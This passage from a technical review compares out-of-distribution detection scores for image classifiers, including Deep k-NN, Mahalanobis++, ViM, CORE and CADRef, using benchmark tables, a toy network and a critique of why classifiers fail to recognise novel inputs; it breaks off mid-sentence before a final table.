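Deep k-NN's threshold is set using only known-class inputs, for instance so that 95% of them are accepted. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them, so the method ranks training examples by angle.

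For the toy network, with k = 1, the scores compare as follows:

| Input | MSP | Residual | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0.99 | 1.0 | 4 | 0.10 |
| c | 0.52 | 0.5 | 49 | 0.74 |

Deep k-NN separates all three, although b's distance is small. Whether it would reject b depends on how far ordinary known inputs lie from their neighbours.

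Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k between 1 and 5,000 and used validation to choose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. A larger k makes the score less sensitive to a few stray training examples, but it also makes small groups harder to distinguish. Averaging the first k distances worked about as well as using only the k-th.

Deep k-NN can use a small sample of the training set, which reduces the memory and time it needs. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and storing 2,048 features for each takes roughly 10 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. With a random 1% of the images, and k reduced from 1,000 to 10 to match, the average AUROC was 84.6%, compared with 84.4% for the full set. The time per image fell from 10.3 milliseconds to 7.0, the same as for MSP. Mahalanobis distance took 35.8 milliseconds.

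### Why the length has to go

Deep k-NN fails without the division by length in steps 2 and 3. When Sun and colleagues left it out on an ImageNet network, FPR95 was 61 points worse. They found that known inputs had longer feature vectors than novel ones, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions.

Suppose a known input and a training example both have features of length 10, at an angle of 60 degrees. The distance between them is 10. A novel input with features of length 2, at 80 degrees to the same training example, is 9.9 away, so it looks more familiar than the known input. After normalisation, the known input is 1.00 away and the novel input is 1.29 away, so the novel input correctly looks less familiar.

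Mahalanobis distance has a related problem, described by Müller and Hein (2025) in *Mahalanobis++*. If the features of a class were normally distributed in about a thousand dimensions, their lengths would be nearly the same. In a SwinV2-B network, however, the lengths varied widely, both within and between classes, and inputs with short features got small Mahalanobis distances whether they were known or novel.

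To test the effect, they rescaled the features of only the novel images. At twice the original length, Mahalanobis distance rejected every novel image. From about half the length down to zero, it accepted them all. By the definition of Σ, the average squared distance of a training example from its own class mean equals the number of features, here 1,024. If the squared distance from the origin to any class mean is less than that, a vector of zeros scores as more typical than the average training image. Plain-coloured pictures and some kinds of artificial noise produce short features, and Mahalanobis distance failed to detect 10 of 17 such artificial sets on this network.

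Like Deep k-NN, Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector by its length, both when estimating the means and covariance and when scoring a new input. With this change, all 17 artificial sets became detectable. Across 44 ImageNet networks and five sets of novel images, the average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, with reductions on 41 of the networks.

The gain from normalisation depends on how the network was trained. One ViT-B/16, trained with the augreg recipe, already had features of similar length, and normalisation slightly worsened its FPR95, from 25.7% to 28.3%. Another ViT-B/16, fine-tuned from the same starting point with different settings, improved from 54.2% to 38.2%. A published result for plain Mahalanobis distance is therefore a poor guide to its performance on a different network.

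Müller and Hein disagree with Sun and colleagues about why feature length is a problem. In Müller and Hein's networks, natural novel images often had longer features than known ones, and only artificial noise tended to have shorter ones. If novel inputs can have either longer or shorter features, length is an unreliable sign of novelty, which is another reason to remove it.

Normalising the features can, however, discard information that would help reject an input. In the toy network, the feature vector (0.5, 0, 0.05) points in exactly the same direction as a, so its nearest-neighbour distance is 0. Its logits are still noticeably small, at (0.5, 0), and give an MSP of 0.62 and an energy score of 0.97, compared with an energy score of 5.01 for a.

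### The 2022 results and later reruns

The original evidence for Deep k-NN on ImageNet came from a ResNet-50 and four sets of novel images: iNaturalist plants, two collections of scenes called SUN and Places, and Textures. Sun and colleagues trained one network in the ordinary way, with cross-entropy. They trained another with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls the features of same-class images together and pushes those of different classes apart. The AUROC, in per cent, was:

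| Training and score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, MSP | 87.7 | 80.9 | 79.8 | 79.6 | 82.0 |
| Ordinary, energy | 90.0 | 85.9 | 82.9 | 86.0 | 86.2 |
| Ordinary, Deep k-NN | 85.9 | 80.1 | 74.1 | 97.4 | 84.4 |
| Contrastive, Deep k-NN | 94.9 | 88.6 | 84.7 | 95.4 | 90.9 |

With ordinary training, Deep k-NN was far better than energy on textures and worse on everything else. Its average FPR95 was lower (54.7% against 58.4%) only because it accepted 10.9% of the textures, compared with 53.7% for energy.

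Contrastive training raised Deep k-NN well above energy's average, but the two figures come from different networks. When Müller and Hein later tested both scores on the same contrastively trained ResNet-50, with a partly different choice of novel images, energy had an AUROC of 87.7% and Deep k-NN 86.4%. Deep k-NN's lead in 2022 therefore can't be attributed to nearest neighbours alone.

A bigger problem is that many of the test images contain objects from ImageNet's own classes. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examined 400 random images from each of the common test sets and found such objects in 59.5% of the Places images and 25.6% of the Textures images. A photograph labelled "hayfield", for example, shows hay, which is an ImageNet class.

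Suppose a score rejected every novel image but treated these hidden known-class images like any others from the known classes. Its AUROC on Places would be only about 70%, because it would rank the 59.5% of images that show known classes at random against the ordinary known inputs. Energy reaches 82.9%, so it must be rejecting many images of known classes in unfamiliar settings. The same calculation gives about 87% for Textures, well below Deep k-NN's 97.4%. Neither result is therefore clean evidence of how well the score detects novelty. The contamination can also hide real differences between scores. On a vision transformer, removing such images from Places lowered the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance by 26.3 points and that of MSP by 19.6.

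More recent reruns cover many more networks. Müller and Hein's averages over 44 ImageNet networks, in per cent, include separate results for NINCO, a set of 5,879 novel images that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked one by one for known objects:

| Score | AUROC, five sets | FPR95, five sets | AUROC, NINCO | FPR95, NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.0 | 52.7 | 84.1 | 58.9 |
| Energy | 81.5 | 53.0 | 80.2 | 58.6 |
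| GEN | 88.4 | 43.6 | 87.3 | 52.0 |
| Deep k-NN | 86.6 | 48.9 | 84.1 | 61.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 89.1 | 42.5 | 88.1 | 53.8 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 91.2 | 34.9 | 90.7 | 42.9 |

Across the five sets, Deep k-NN had a higher AUROC than energy on 33 of the 44 networks, but energy is a weak baseline here. GEN, which needs only the softmax probabilities, did better than Deep k-NN on average, and even MSP matched Deep k-NN's AUROC on the cleaned NINCO images.

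In *DAVIS*, Hassan et al. (2026) found Deep k-NN even weaker on three smaller convolutional networks. On a DenseNet-121, its average AUROC was 71.7%, against 87.5% for energy and 82.7% for MSP, and results on a MobileNet-v2 were similar. On an EfficientNet-b0, Deep k-NN averaged 74.7%, energy 75.6% and MSP 82.5%.

The current case for features therefore depends much more on Mahalanobis++ than on Deep k-NN. The success of Mahalanobis++ suggests that the assumption of normal distributions was less harmful than the uneven lengths of the feature vectors. Both methods compare the directions of these vectors, but Mahalanobis++ also accounts for which deviations are common in the training data, while Deep k-NN counts all deviations equally. *MM++* (2026) extends Mahalanobis++ by computing one joint distance from the normalised features of several layers.

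### A theorem about nearest neighbours

Sun and colleagues also offer a proof that Deep k-NN makes the best possible decisions under certain conditions. Let ε be the share of novel inputs, and let p_in and p_out be the densities of known and novel inputs in the space of normalised features. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is known is

P(known | h) = (1 − ε) p_in / ((1 − ε) p_in + ε p_out)

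and the best detector accepts an input when this probability reaches some level β. Both densities are unknown. Deep k-NN estimates the first one from the distance r_k, since a ball that reaches the k-th of n training examples is small where examples are dense:

p_in ≈ k / (n · c · r_k^(d−1))

where c is a constant and d is the number of features. For p_out, the theorem assumes that novel inputs have the same density c₀ everywhere that p_in is below a cut-off, and never occur where it is above. The probability of being known then depends only on p_in, and hence only on r_k. Accepting an input when

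r_k^(d−1) ≤ k (1 − β)(1 − ε) / (n · c · β · ε · c₀)

gives exactly the same decisions as Bayes' rule with the estimated densities.

The algebra is right, but the result depends mostly on the assumption. The proof sets the cut-off for p_out at the density where the decision changes from accept to reject, so it assumes that novel inputs exist only where the rule rejects.

The result also concerns estimated densities, which may be inaccurate. The bound on their error contains the term (k/n)^(1/(d−1)), which should shrink as the training set grows but is still 0.997 for ImageNet and a ResNet-50 with k = 1,000. The estimates could be better if the features occupy a much lower-dimensional surface, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

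Sun and colleagues defend the assumption that novel inputs are spread evenly over the sphere as a way to express ignorance about what those inputs will look like. Taken literally, the assumption is false for a ResNet-50, because its features are averages of activations that can't be negative. The signs of the 2048 coordinates divide the sphere into 2^2048 equal regions, and every input, known or novel, lands in the one where no coordinate is negative. No novel input ever appears in the other regions, even though the training density there is zero.

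The assumption matters because the best ranking depends on the ratio of p_in to p_out. For example, one region of feature space might contain 100 known and 50 novel inputs, and another region of the same size might contain 20 known inputs and 1 novel one. Deep k-NN ranks the first region higher because training examples are denser there, even though a third of its inputs are novel, compared with one in 21 in the second.

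Real novel inputs that resemble the known classes do seem to lie near them. In Müller and Hein's tests, Deep k-NN accepted 69.5% of the novel images in the two sets closest to ImageNet, and energy accepted 64.0%. In the three more distant sets, Deep k-NN accepted 35.1% and energy 45.7%. A density score should perform this way if similar novel inputs lie in the dense regions that the theorem leaves empty.

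Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a harder test from 655 images in ImageNet's own validation set that show none of its thousand classes. One of them, labelled "electric ray", shows a Denison barb, an aquarium fish. They tried 21 post-hoc scores on eight networks. Mahalanobis++ or its relative variant had the lowest FPR95 on six of the networks, which supports Müller and Hein's ranking. But even the best combination of score and network accepted 64.4% of the novel images, and the best score on a ResNet-50 accepted 80.2%. On EVA02-L, a large network, the best score for each set accepted 16.9% of the NINCO images but 65.0% of these. These images are an extreme selection, because people had already mistaken each one for a known class.

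Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested networks that match images with written class names. One of them, SigLIP2-g, accepted 71.8% of the novel images when given only the names of the known classes, and 6.0% when also given the correct names of the novel classes. Its features could therefore separate most of these images, but only with information about where the novel inputs lie. Bayes' rule requires that information, and training data from the known classes can't supply it.

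## The case for combining features and logits: ViM and its successors

In the toy network, input b has the same logits as a training example, and input c has the same residual as a training example. Wang and colleagues combined the logits and the residual in Virtual-logit Matching (ViM), which flags both inputs. ViM adds an extra class, roughly "none of these", and computes its logit from the residual. A large logit for this class alongside small logits for the real classes suggests a novel input.

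### Building the extra logit

ViM starts from the residual r, the length of the part of the shifted feature vector that lies outside the D main directions of the training features. For ImageNet, Wang and colleagues estimated these directions from 200,000 training images. Each new input then goes through three steps:

1. Compute its residual r.
2. Multiply r by a constant α to get the virtual logit, αr.
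3. Add the virtual logit to the list of real logits, apply softmax to the whole list, and use the probability of the extra class as the score.

ViM = exp(αr) / (Σ_j exp(z_j) + exp(αr))

A high ViM score means reject, the opposite of the convention for MSP and energy.

Shifting the origin to o removes the bias completely only if Wo = −b, an equation that usually has no solution when a network has fewer features than classes. On a ViT-B, with 768 features and 1,000 classes, the shift therefore removes the bias only approximately. This approximation affects the residual but not the real logits, which ViM takes directly from the network.

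The constant α is necessary because softmax is very sensitive to scale. If residuals were around 0.5 and the largest logits around 20, the extra class would always get a probability near zero. Wang and colleagues set

α = (mean of the largest logit) / (mean residual)

with both means taken over training images, so that the virtual logit is on average as large as the largest real one.

In the toy training set, the largest logit is always 5 and the residual is always 0.5, so α = 10. The three inputs then score as follows:

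| Input | Real logits | Residual | Virtual logit | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (5, 0) | 0.5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| b | (5, 0) | 1.0 | 10 | 0.99 |
| c | (2.6, 2.5) | 0.5 | 5 | 0.85 |

Input b scores high because its virtual logit is large, and input c scores high because its real logits are small. Input a, which coincides with a training example, scores about one half.

### The same ranking by subtraction

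ViM looks like a probability, but its ranking comes from a simple difference. Let E be the energy score, so that Σ_j exp(z_j) = exp(E). Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(αr) gives

ViM = 1 / (1 + exp(E − αr))

and therefore

log(ViM / (1 − ViM)) = αr − E

The left side rises whenever ViM rises, so ranking inputs by ViM is the same as ranking them by α × residual − energy score. This difference is −0.01, 4.99 and 1.76 for a, b and c. Computing it directly also avoids the rounding that makes softmax probabilities tie near 1.

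The expanded Mahalanobis score has a similar structure, with logit-like class terms minus a term that does not depend on the class. ViM takes the class terms from the trained last layer, while the Mahalanobis score computes them from class means and a covariance matrix.

The subtraction also casts doubt on Wang and colleagues' reason for their choice of α, which is that matching the two means gives the two sources equal importance. Adding a constant to either term leaves the ranking unchanged, so the influence of each term depends on how much it varies between inputs. If every input had the same residual, ViM would rank inputs as energy does, whatever the value of α. The means are also partly arbitrary. Adding 5 to both biases of the toy network leaves its softmax output unchanged but doubles α to 20.

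Wang and colleagues multiplied α by various factors on two networks, and no factor did better overall than leaving α unchanged. Changing D over a wide range also made little difference.

Like energy, ViM can accept an input whose top known classes are nearly tied. In the toy network, an input with features (5, 5, 0.5) has logits (5, 5), so its label is a guess between the two classes. Its ViM score is still only 0.33, which makes it more acceptable than input a. The SIRC score of Xia and Bouganis, which is meant to reject both mistakes and novel inputs, starts from a softmax score instead.

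### The 2022 ImageNet tests

Wang and colleagues tested ViM on six ImageNet networks with four sets of novel images. Two of the sets were textures and iNaturalist plants. They built the third, OpenImage-O, from 17,632 varied photographs, each checked by at least two people. The fourth was ImageNet-O, a set of images that its creators selected because they fool classifiers. On BiT, a convolutional network, the AUROC in per cent was:

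| Score | OpenImage-O | Texture | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.2 | 79.8 | 87.9 | 57.1 | 77.3 |
| Energy | 84.8 | 81.1 | 84.5 | 63.6 | 78.5 |
| KL Matching | 89.0 | 86.9 | 93.0 | 65.7 | 83.6 |
| Residual | 80.6 | 97.7 | 76.8 | 81.6 | 84.1 |
| ReAct | 88.9 | 90.6 | 91.5 | 67.1 | 84.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 83.1 | 97.3 | 85.7 | 80.4 | 86.6 |
| ViM | 91.5 | 98.9 | 89.3 | 83.9 | 90.9 |

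KL Matching compares an input's softmax probabilities with the average probabilities for each class. ReAct caps unusually large feature values and then computes the energy score.

ViM did better than both of its components on every set, which is good evidence that they carry different information, but it came third on iNaturalist. Wang and colleagues attribute this to small residuals, which averaged 4.65 on iNaturalist, 5.04 on OpenImage-O, 5.16 on ImageNet-O and 8.16 on Texture. The AUROC of the residual alone rises in the same order. Unfamiliar plants look enough like ImageNet's photographs of living things that their features stay close to the main directions of the training data, while the features of texture close-ups lie farther away.

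ViM's lead on BiT depends heavily on two of the four sets, Texture and ImageNet-O, where the feature-based scores were far ahead of the logit-based ones. On the other two sets, KL Matching averaged 91.0%, slightly above ViM's 90.4%. ImageNet-O is also designed to be difficult for logit-based scores. *CADRef* (Ling, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that MSP on a ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 28.6% on ImageNet-O, far below chance.

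On the other five networks, ViM again had the highest average AUROC, though sometimes narrowly. On a ViT it reached 96.2%, compared with 96.0% for Mahalanobis distance and 94.9% for energy. On DeiT, another vision transformer, ViM reached 85.3% and Mahalanobis distance reached 85.0%, but MSP had a better FPR95 than either.

Wang and colleagues also present ViM as much faster than Mahalanobis distance. With the features already computed, ViM took 1.5 seconds to score OpenImage-O, while Mahalanobis distance took 2,135 seconds. Most of that difference must come from the implementation, because Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, measured about 0.01 milliseconds per image for both methods.

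Later comparisons cast doubt on ViM's lead. Across the seven ImageNet networks that Ling and colleagues tested, ViM had a higher average AUROC than GEN, which uses only softmax probabilities (84.8% versus 83.2%), but a slightly worse average FPR95 (60.0% versus 59.2%).

### When adding two scores helps

On iNaturalist with the BiT model, AUROC was 84.5% for energy, 76.8% for the residual and 89.3% for ViM, which combines the two. A weaker score can improve a stronger one if they make different errors, and we can calculate the gain with a simple model.

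Suppose each of two scores is normally distributed, with the same spread for known and novel inputs. Let d₁ and d₂ be the gaps between the known and novel means, in standard deviations, and let ρ be the correlation between the scores within each group. After scaling to equal spread, the sum of the scores separates the groups by

d = (d₁ + d₂) / √(2(1 + ρ))

and its AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Starting from a score with an AUROC of 80%, the result depends on the score added to it:

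| Second score | Correlation | AUROC of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC 80% | 0 | 88% |
| AUROC 80% | 0.75 | 82% |
| AUROC 50% (chance) | 0 | 72% |

Adding a second score helps a lot if it is as good as the first and independent of it, barely helps if it mostly repeats the first, and does harm if it is noise. The case for combining scores therefore depends on evidence that both are informative and fail on different inputs.

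### CORE: confidence plus the direction of the remainder

Yang, Kim and Bahk designed their score, CORE, to make the two failures as independent as possible. For an input with predicted class k, they split the features into a part along that class's weight vector w_k and a remainder:

h_∥ = ((h · w_k) / |w_k|²) w_k

h_⊥ = h − h_∥

The part along w_k determines the top logit, apart from the bias, and Yang and colleagues use the energy score to measure this confidence. They also average the remainder, h_⊥, over the training images of each class. An input's membership score is the cosine similarity between its h_⊥ and the average for its predicted class. CORE standardises both scores, using their means and standard deviations on training images, and adds them. Unlike ViM's α, standardising equalises the scores' spreads.

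The membership score works because images of one class tend to have remainders that point in similar directions. Novel images that the network assigns to the class match those directions less well. The average cosines of the two groups differed by 0.27 on a ViT-B and 0.33 on a Swin-B, but by only 0.05 to 0.09 on three convolutional networks.

ViM measures the length of the remainder, regardless of class. CORE measures only the remainder's direction for the predicted class, so it can't separate a from b in the toy network. The two inputs have the same logits, and their remainders, (0, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0, 1), differ only in length.

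Yang and colleagues argue that the two scores fail almost independently because the two parts of the feature vector are perpendicular, but perpendicular parts can still grow and shrink together. The energy score also depends on the remainder, because it includes the logits of the other classes. For c, the remainder is (0, 2.5, 0.5), and the 2.5 is the second class's logit. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and measured the correlation directly. For known-class images, it was below 0.1 on three networks, 0.32 on a ResNet-50 and 0.49 on a WideResNet.

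Those correlations are mostly low, but they are measured over all known-class images and are weak evidence about the hard cases. On the Swin-B, energy had an average AUROC of 84.0% and membership 88.2%. Under the normal model, two independent scores with these AUROCs would reach about 94% together, while CORE reached 90.7%. The calculation is rough because the AUROCs are averages over eight sets of novel images, but it suggests that the two scores fail together more often than the correlation implies.

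*Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) also combines scores that tend to fail in different cases. It labels individual pixels, giving a subspace score a weight of 0.6 and energy a weight of 0.4.

Adding the two scores is also a less strict rule than Yang and colleagues suggest. They describe it as rejecting an input if either score is unusually low, but a standardised confidence of +3 cancels a membership of −3. A smoothed minimum of the two scores is closer to the rule they describe. It did slightly worse in their tests, with an average AUROC of 83.8% against 84.9% for the sum, so letting a high score offset a low one was apparently useful.

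### How far CORE leads

Yang and colleagues compared CORE with 16 other scores on five networks, two trained on CIFAR-100 and three on ImageNet. The average AUROC over eight sets of novel images, in per cent, was:

| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B, ImageNet | Swin-B, ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 80.3 | 77.2 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 84.0 | 80.6 |
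| Membership alone | 75.3 | 76.3 | 84.3 | 82.3 | 88.2 | 81.3 |
| CORE | 82.1 | 80.8 | 86.7 | 84.3 | 90.7 | 84.9 |
| ViM | 80.3 | 78.5 | 82.4 | 77.4 | 89.6 | 81.6 |
| Mahalanobis, normalised features | 81.1 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 84.1 | 89.3 | 83.6 |
| ComboOOD | 87.7 | 85.1 | 76.7 | 71.2 | 81.7 | 80.5 |

CORE beat both of its components on all five networks, so combining them helped on average. ViM was less reliable and did worse than energy alone on the ViT-B.

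CORE's lead over other methods is less secure. On the ResNet-50 it tied with SCALE, which rescales the features before computing energy. On the ViT-B it was only 0.2 points ahead of Mahalanobis distance on normalised features. ComboOOD, which adds a Mahalanobis distance to a nearest-neighbour score, was well ahead on both CIFAR-100 networks. Most of that lead came from images of house numbers and two collections of scaled-down scene photographs.

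ComboOOD's poor results on ImageNet are largely due to the test conditions. For the ImageNet networks, Yang and colleagues gave every score only 1% of the training images, about 13 per class. This suits CORE, which estimates one direction per class, but nearest-neighbour methods need many more examples. With all the training images, ComboOOD rose from 76.7% to 82.4% on the ResNet-50, from 71.2% to 83.7% on the ViT-B and from 81.7% to 89.9% on the Swin-B. CORE gained less than a point on each. ComboOOD then averages 85.8% over the five networks, and CORE averages 85.3%. ComboOOD doesn't use the logits, so part of the benefit credited to mixing features and logits may come from combining any two different scores.

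Someone with few training images or little memory still has good reason to prefer CORE. On a ResNet-50, it stores about 8 megabytes and needs only a few vector operations per image.

CORE also does poorly on novel inputs that closely resemble the known classes. On SSB-hard, a set of novel classes close to those of ImageNet, CORE had an AUROC of 67.6% with the ResNet-50, compared with 70.3% for energy and 70.7% for MSP. The result was similar when the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 was given CIFAR-10 images, with 77.4% for CORE and 79.2% for energy. Yang and colleagues explain that very similar classes share the direction of their remainders. The membership score then contributes mostly noise, as in the last row of the normal model's table.

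### CADRef: adjusting a distance by the logits

Ling and colleagues start from the features and use the logits only to adjust the result. Their basic score, CARef, compares an input's features with the average features of the training images that the network assigned to the same class. It sums the absolute differences over all features and divides by the sum of the input's absolute feature values. Inputs with a high score are rejected.

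Their full method, CADRef, splits this difference into two parts. The first comes from features whose deviation from the class average raises the top logit, and the second from features whose deviation lowers it. Ling and colleagues found that the first part separated known from novel inputs well at low energy scores but poorly at high ones. CADRef therefore divides the first part by the input's energy score, so that the same deviation counts for less when the logits are large. It divides the second part by the average energy score of the training images, only to put both parts on the same scale. It then adds the two.

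Over seven ImageNet networks, CADRef had an average AUROC of 88.2% and an FPR95 of 50.3%, both better than ViM's. CARef, which uses the features without the logit adjustment, reached 87.7% and 52.6%, so the adjustment added only half a point of AUROC. On CIFAR-100 the adjustment raised AUROC more, from 88.3% to 90.6%, but ViM did better still, with 91.5%.

Ling and colleagues also compared each combination with its feature-based part on three difficult sets. The AUROC, in per cent, was:

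| Score | ImageNet-O | SSB-hard | NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 50.3 | 67.0 | 72.4 |
| Residual | 76.4 | 57.1 | 70.5 |
| ViM | 74.7 | 68.8 | 81.7 |
| CARef | 78.0 | 72.3 | 83.7 |
| CADRef | 75.3 | 74.6 | 85.4 |

On ImageNet-O, where energy was no better than chance, adding it made both feature-based scores worse. On NINCO, ViM's two components performed about equally well, and combining them gained more than nine points over either one alone. A user can't tell in advance which case applies, because the usefulness of energy depends on the novel inputs.

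### The Hybrid-Add test

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested whether feature-based and logit-based scores fail on different inputs. Their deliberately simple score, Hybrid-Add, adds normalised MSP and Mahalanobis distance. On Textures, it beat both components on some networks. It had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or on ImageNet-OOD, a set of classes from the larger ImageNet collection that don't overlap with the usual thousand. ViM didn't consistently beat MSP and Mahalanobis distance either. For vision transformers on ImageNet-OOD, it was little or no better than Mahalanobis distance alone, and sometimes worse.

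Li, Lu and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of score often fail for the same reason. The logits are a function of the features, so if a novel input has the same features as a known one, it also has the same logits, and no combination of the two scores can separate the inputs. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes a milder version of the problem, in which a network's features vary mainly in the few directions that distinguish its classes. A novel input that differs from known inputs in other directions then gets nearly the same nearest-neighbour distance, MSP and energy score as they do.

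This is a strong objection to the idea that combining scores makes detection reliable in general, but a weaker one to every combination, because Hybrid-Add combines only one pair of scores, with equal weights. Its Mahalanobis distance also lacks the length normalisation that improved results for most networks in Müller and Hein's tests. The nine-point gain on NINCO shows that features and logits can complement each other even on carefully checked images.

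Another combination improved detection of novel classes close to the known ones, where Hybrid-Add and CORE had trouble. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) adds a signal called PLUS, based on a subspace of the features, to existing scores. On SSB-hard and NINCO, PLUS raised the average AUROC of MSP from 75.9% to 79.5% and that of ViM from 77.8% to 80.4%. On three sets of more distant images, ViM improved only from 93.8% to 94.1%. Even with PLUS, ViM accepted 69.0% of the novel images in SSB-hard and NINCO at the threshold that keeps 95% of known ones.

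## The case against both: classifiers are not trained to recognise novelty

The Hybrid-Add test was part of a broader criticism of the field by Li, Lu and colleagues, who argue that no score taken from an ordinary classifier measures what OOD detection requires, whether it uses features, logits or both. A classifier is trained only to tell its known classes apart, so it need not learn what distinguishes those classes from everything else. A network trained on cats and dogs may confidently classify an airplane as a dog if the airplane shares the traits that separate dogs from cats.

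Feature-based scores measure how unusual an input's features are, and MSP measures the probability the network assigns to its predicted label, but neither measures the odds that the input is novel. As in the theorem about Deep k-NN, those odds depend on both p_in and p_out, the densities of known and novel inputs, and the training data for a classifier trained only on known classes contains no samples from p_out.

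A version of the argument appeared at the ICML machine learning conference in 2025 as *Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection*. Its title and abstract limit the claim to supervised classifiers, but the extended version also criticises generative models, which learn the distribution of the inputs.

### When known and novel inputs share features

In the simplest demonstration, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), reached 95% accuracy, and then tested it on pictures of dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known images with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', presumably because any feature that marks an animal is enough to tell cats from airplanes and trucks.

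Training on only three classes is unusually narrow. Li and colleagues measured the overlap in ImageNet networks by training an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the features of both known and novel images. They tested it on held-out images, using two ResNets, two vision transformers and three sets of novel images. Even though the oracle had trained on novel images, which no real detector can do, it could not cleanly separate known images from the more difficult novel ones. Li and colleagues call 1 minus the oracle's AUROC an irreducible error for every feature-based score.

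A linear oracle can't establish such a limit. Suppose a single feature is 0 for every known input, −1 for half of the novel inputs and 1 for the other half. A linear classifier can only rank these inputs in increasing or decreasing order of the feature, so its AUROC is 50%, while distance from 0 separates known from novel inputs perfectly. The highest achievable AUROC is that of the ratio p_in/p_out, computed on the features, and a linear classifier may fall short of it.

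*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) uses a similar linear probe, arguing that most networks end in a linear layer, so the probe reflects what the network can exploit. This is reasonable for logit-based scores, but Mahalanobis distance and Deep k-NN aren't linear. Even so, the oracle's errors are good evidence that features overlap, because a linear classifier is much less restricted with a thousand features than with one.

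The overlap shrinks slowly as networks grow. Li and colleagues compared 12 networks, up to a ViT-G/14 trained on internet-scale data with DINOv2, a method that needs no labels. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle's AUROC for the ViT-G/14 was still below 95%.

Errors in ImageNet's labels probably explain only a small part of that. Rozumnyi and colleagues found their 655 novel images among 2,597 validation images that an earlier reannotation had left without a class, and they judged another 980 too unclear to label. These 1,635 images make up 3.3% of the validation set. If a detector ranked them at random among the novel images but was otherwise perfect, it would lose only 1.6 points of AUROC.

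### Useful features differ between novel inputs

A distance score can also perform poorly when the features contain the information needed to detect novel inputs. If the features of known inputs are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and novel inputs differ only in one feature, whose mean is 4 higher, Mahalanobis distance on that feature alone has an AUROC of 99.5%. Adding 31 features with the same distribution in both groups lowers the AUROC to about 88%, and adding 999 instead lowers it to 60%. The difference between the groups is unchanged, but the added features make the distance vary more at random, which obscures that difference.

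Li and colleagues measured this effect by finding the directions in which the known and novel features together varied most. They computed Mahalanobis distance using only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions and kept whichever number worked best. AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average across the four networks. On the vision transformers, this closed nearly all the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which can use only known data to discount unhelpful directions, gave these transformers little or no improvement on ImageNet-OOD.

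The best directions for detecting one set of novel images could be bad for another. On a ViT-S/16, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of those images but made it worse for Textures and iNaturalist.

Balachandran (2026) gives a formal reason in *Decodable but Not Detectable*. If novel inputs differ from known ones by a shift in the mean, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance depends on the length of the shift relative to the variation among known inputs, not on its direction. We can't tell from known data alone which direction to weight more heavily.

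Balachandran also found a large gap in practice. On a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, a linear classifier trained on the features of both known and CIFAR-10 images separated the two groups with an AUROC of 95.3%. The better of Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance reached only 63.5% on the same features. Distance scores did much better on novel inputs that were less like the known classes, with the better of the two reaching 75% to 100% across 18 such pairings of a network with a novel dataset.

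Some of the loss can be avoided without novel data. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix in Mahalanobis distance with the identity matrix, which gives every direction equal weight, and a ResNet-50's detection of ImageNet-OOD images steadily improved. Balachandran made a similar change with a different kind of feature and saw gains of up to 8 points in most tests, with slight losses in a few. The length normalisation in Mahalanobis++ also uses only known data and helps most networks. Knowing the novel inputs therefore probably matters less than the 10-point gain from selecting directions suggests.

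### Uncertain labels and unfamiliar inputs

Logit-based scores have a further problem, because a network can assign high confidence to a novel input and low confidence to a known one. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist. MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and the averages for maximum logit, energy and entropy were also above 60%.

Results varied considerably between networks. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP accepted 83.2% of the novel images with a ResNet-18 and 56.2% with the ViT-G/14. Maximum logit accepted 84.6% with the ResNet-18 and 44.8% with the ViT-G/14.

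One of Li and colleagues' language examples doesn't support their argument. They used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. MSP accepted 95.6% of the sentence pairs in the SNLI dataset, which they count as a failure. But SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, with sentences drawn from image captions, so this is covariate shift. A user would want to accept every pair that the model labels correctly.

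To study uncertainty about known inputs, Li and colleagues used ImageNet photographs that show more than one of its classes, as identified by human annotations. The networks' predictions were much less confident on these images than on other known ones, and logit-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

Mixing up uncertain known inputs with novel ones does little harm if the network gets most of the uncertain ones wrong, since a user who wants correct labels should reject both. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, provide some support for this reply. They built the dataset of that name from 31,807 images in 637 classes and tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. The average AUROC, in per cent, was:

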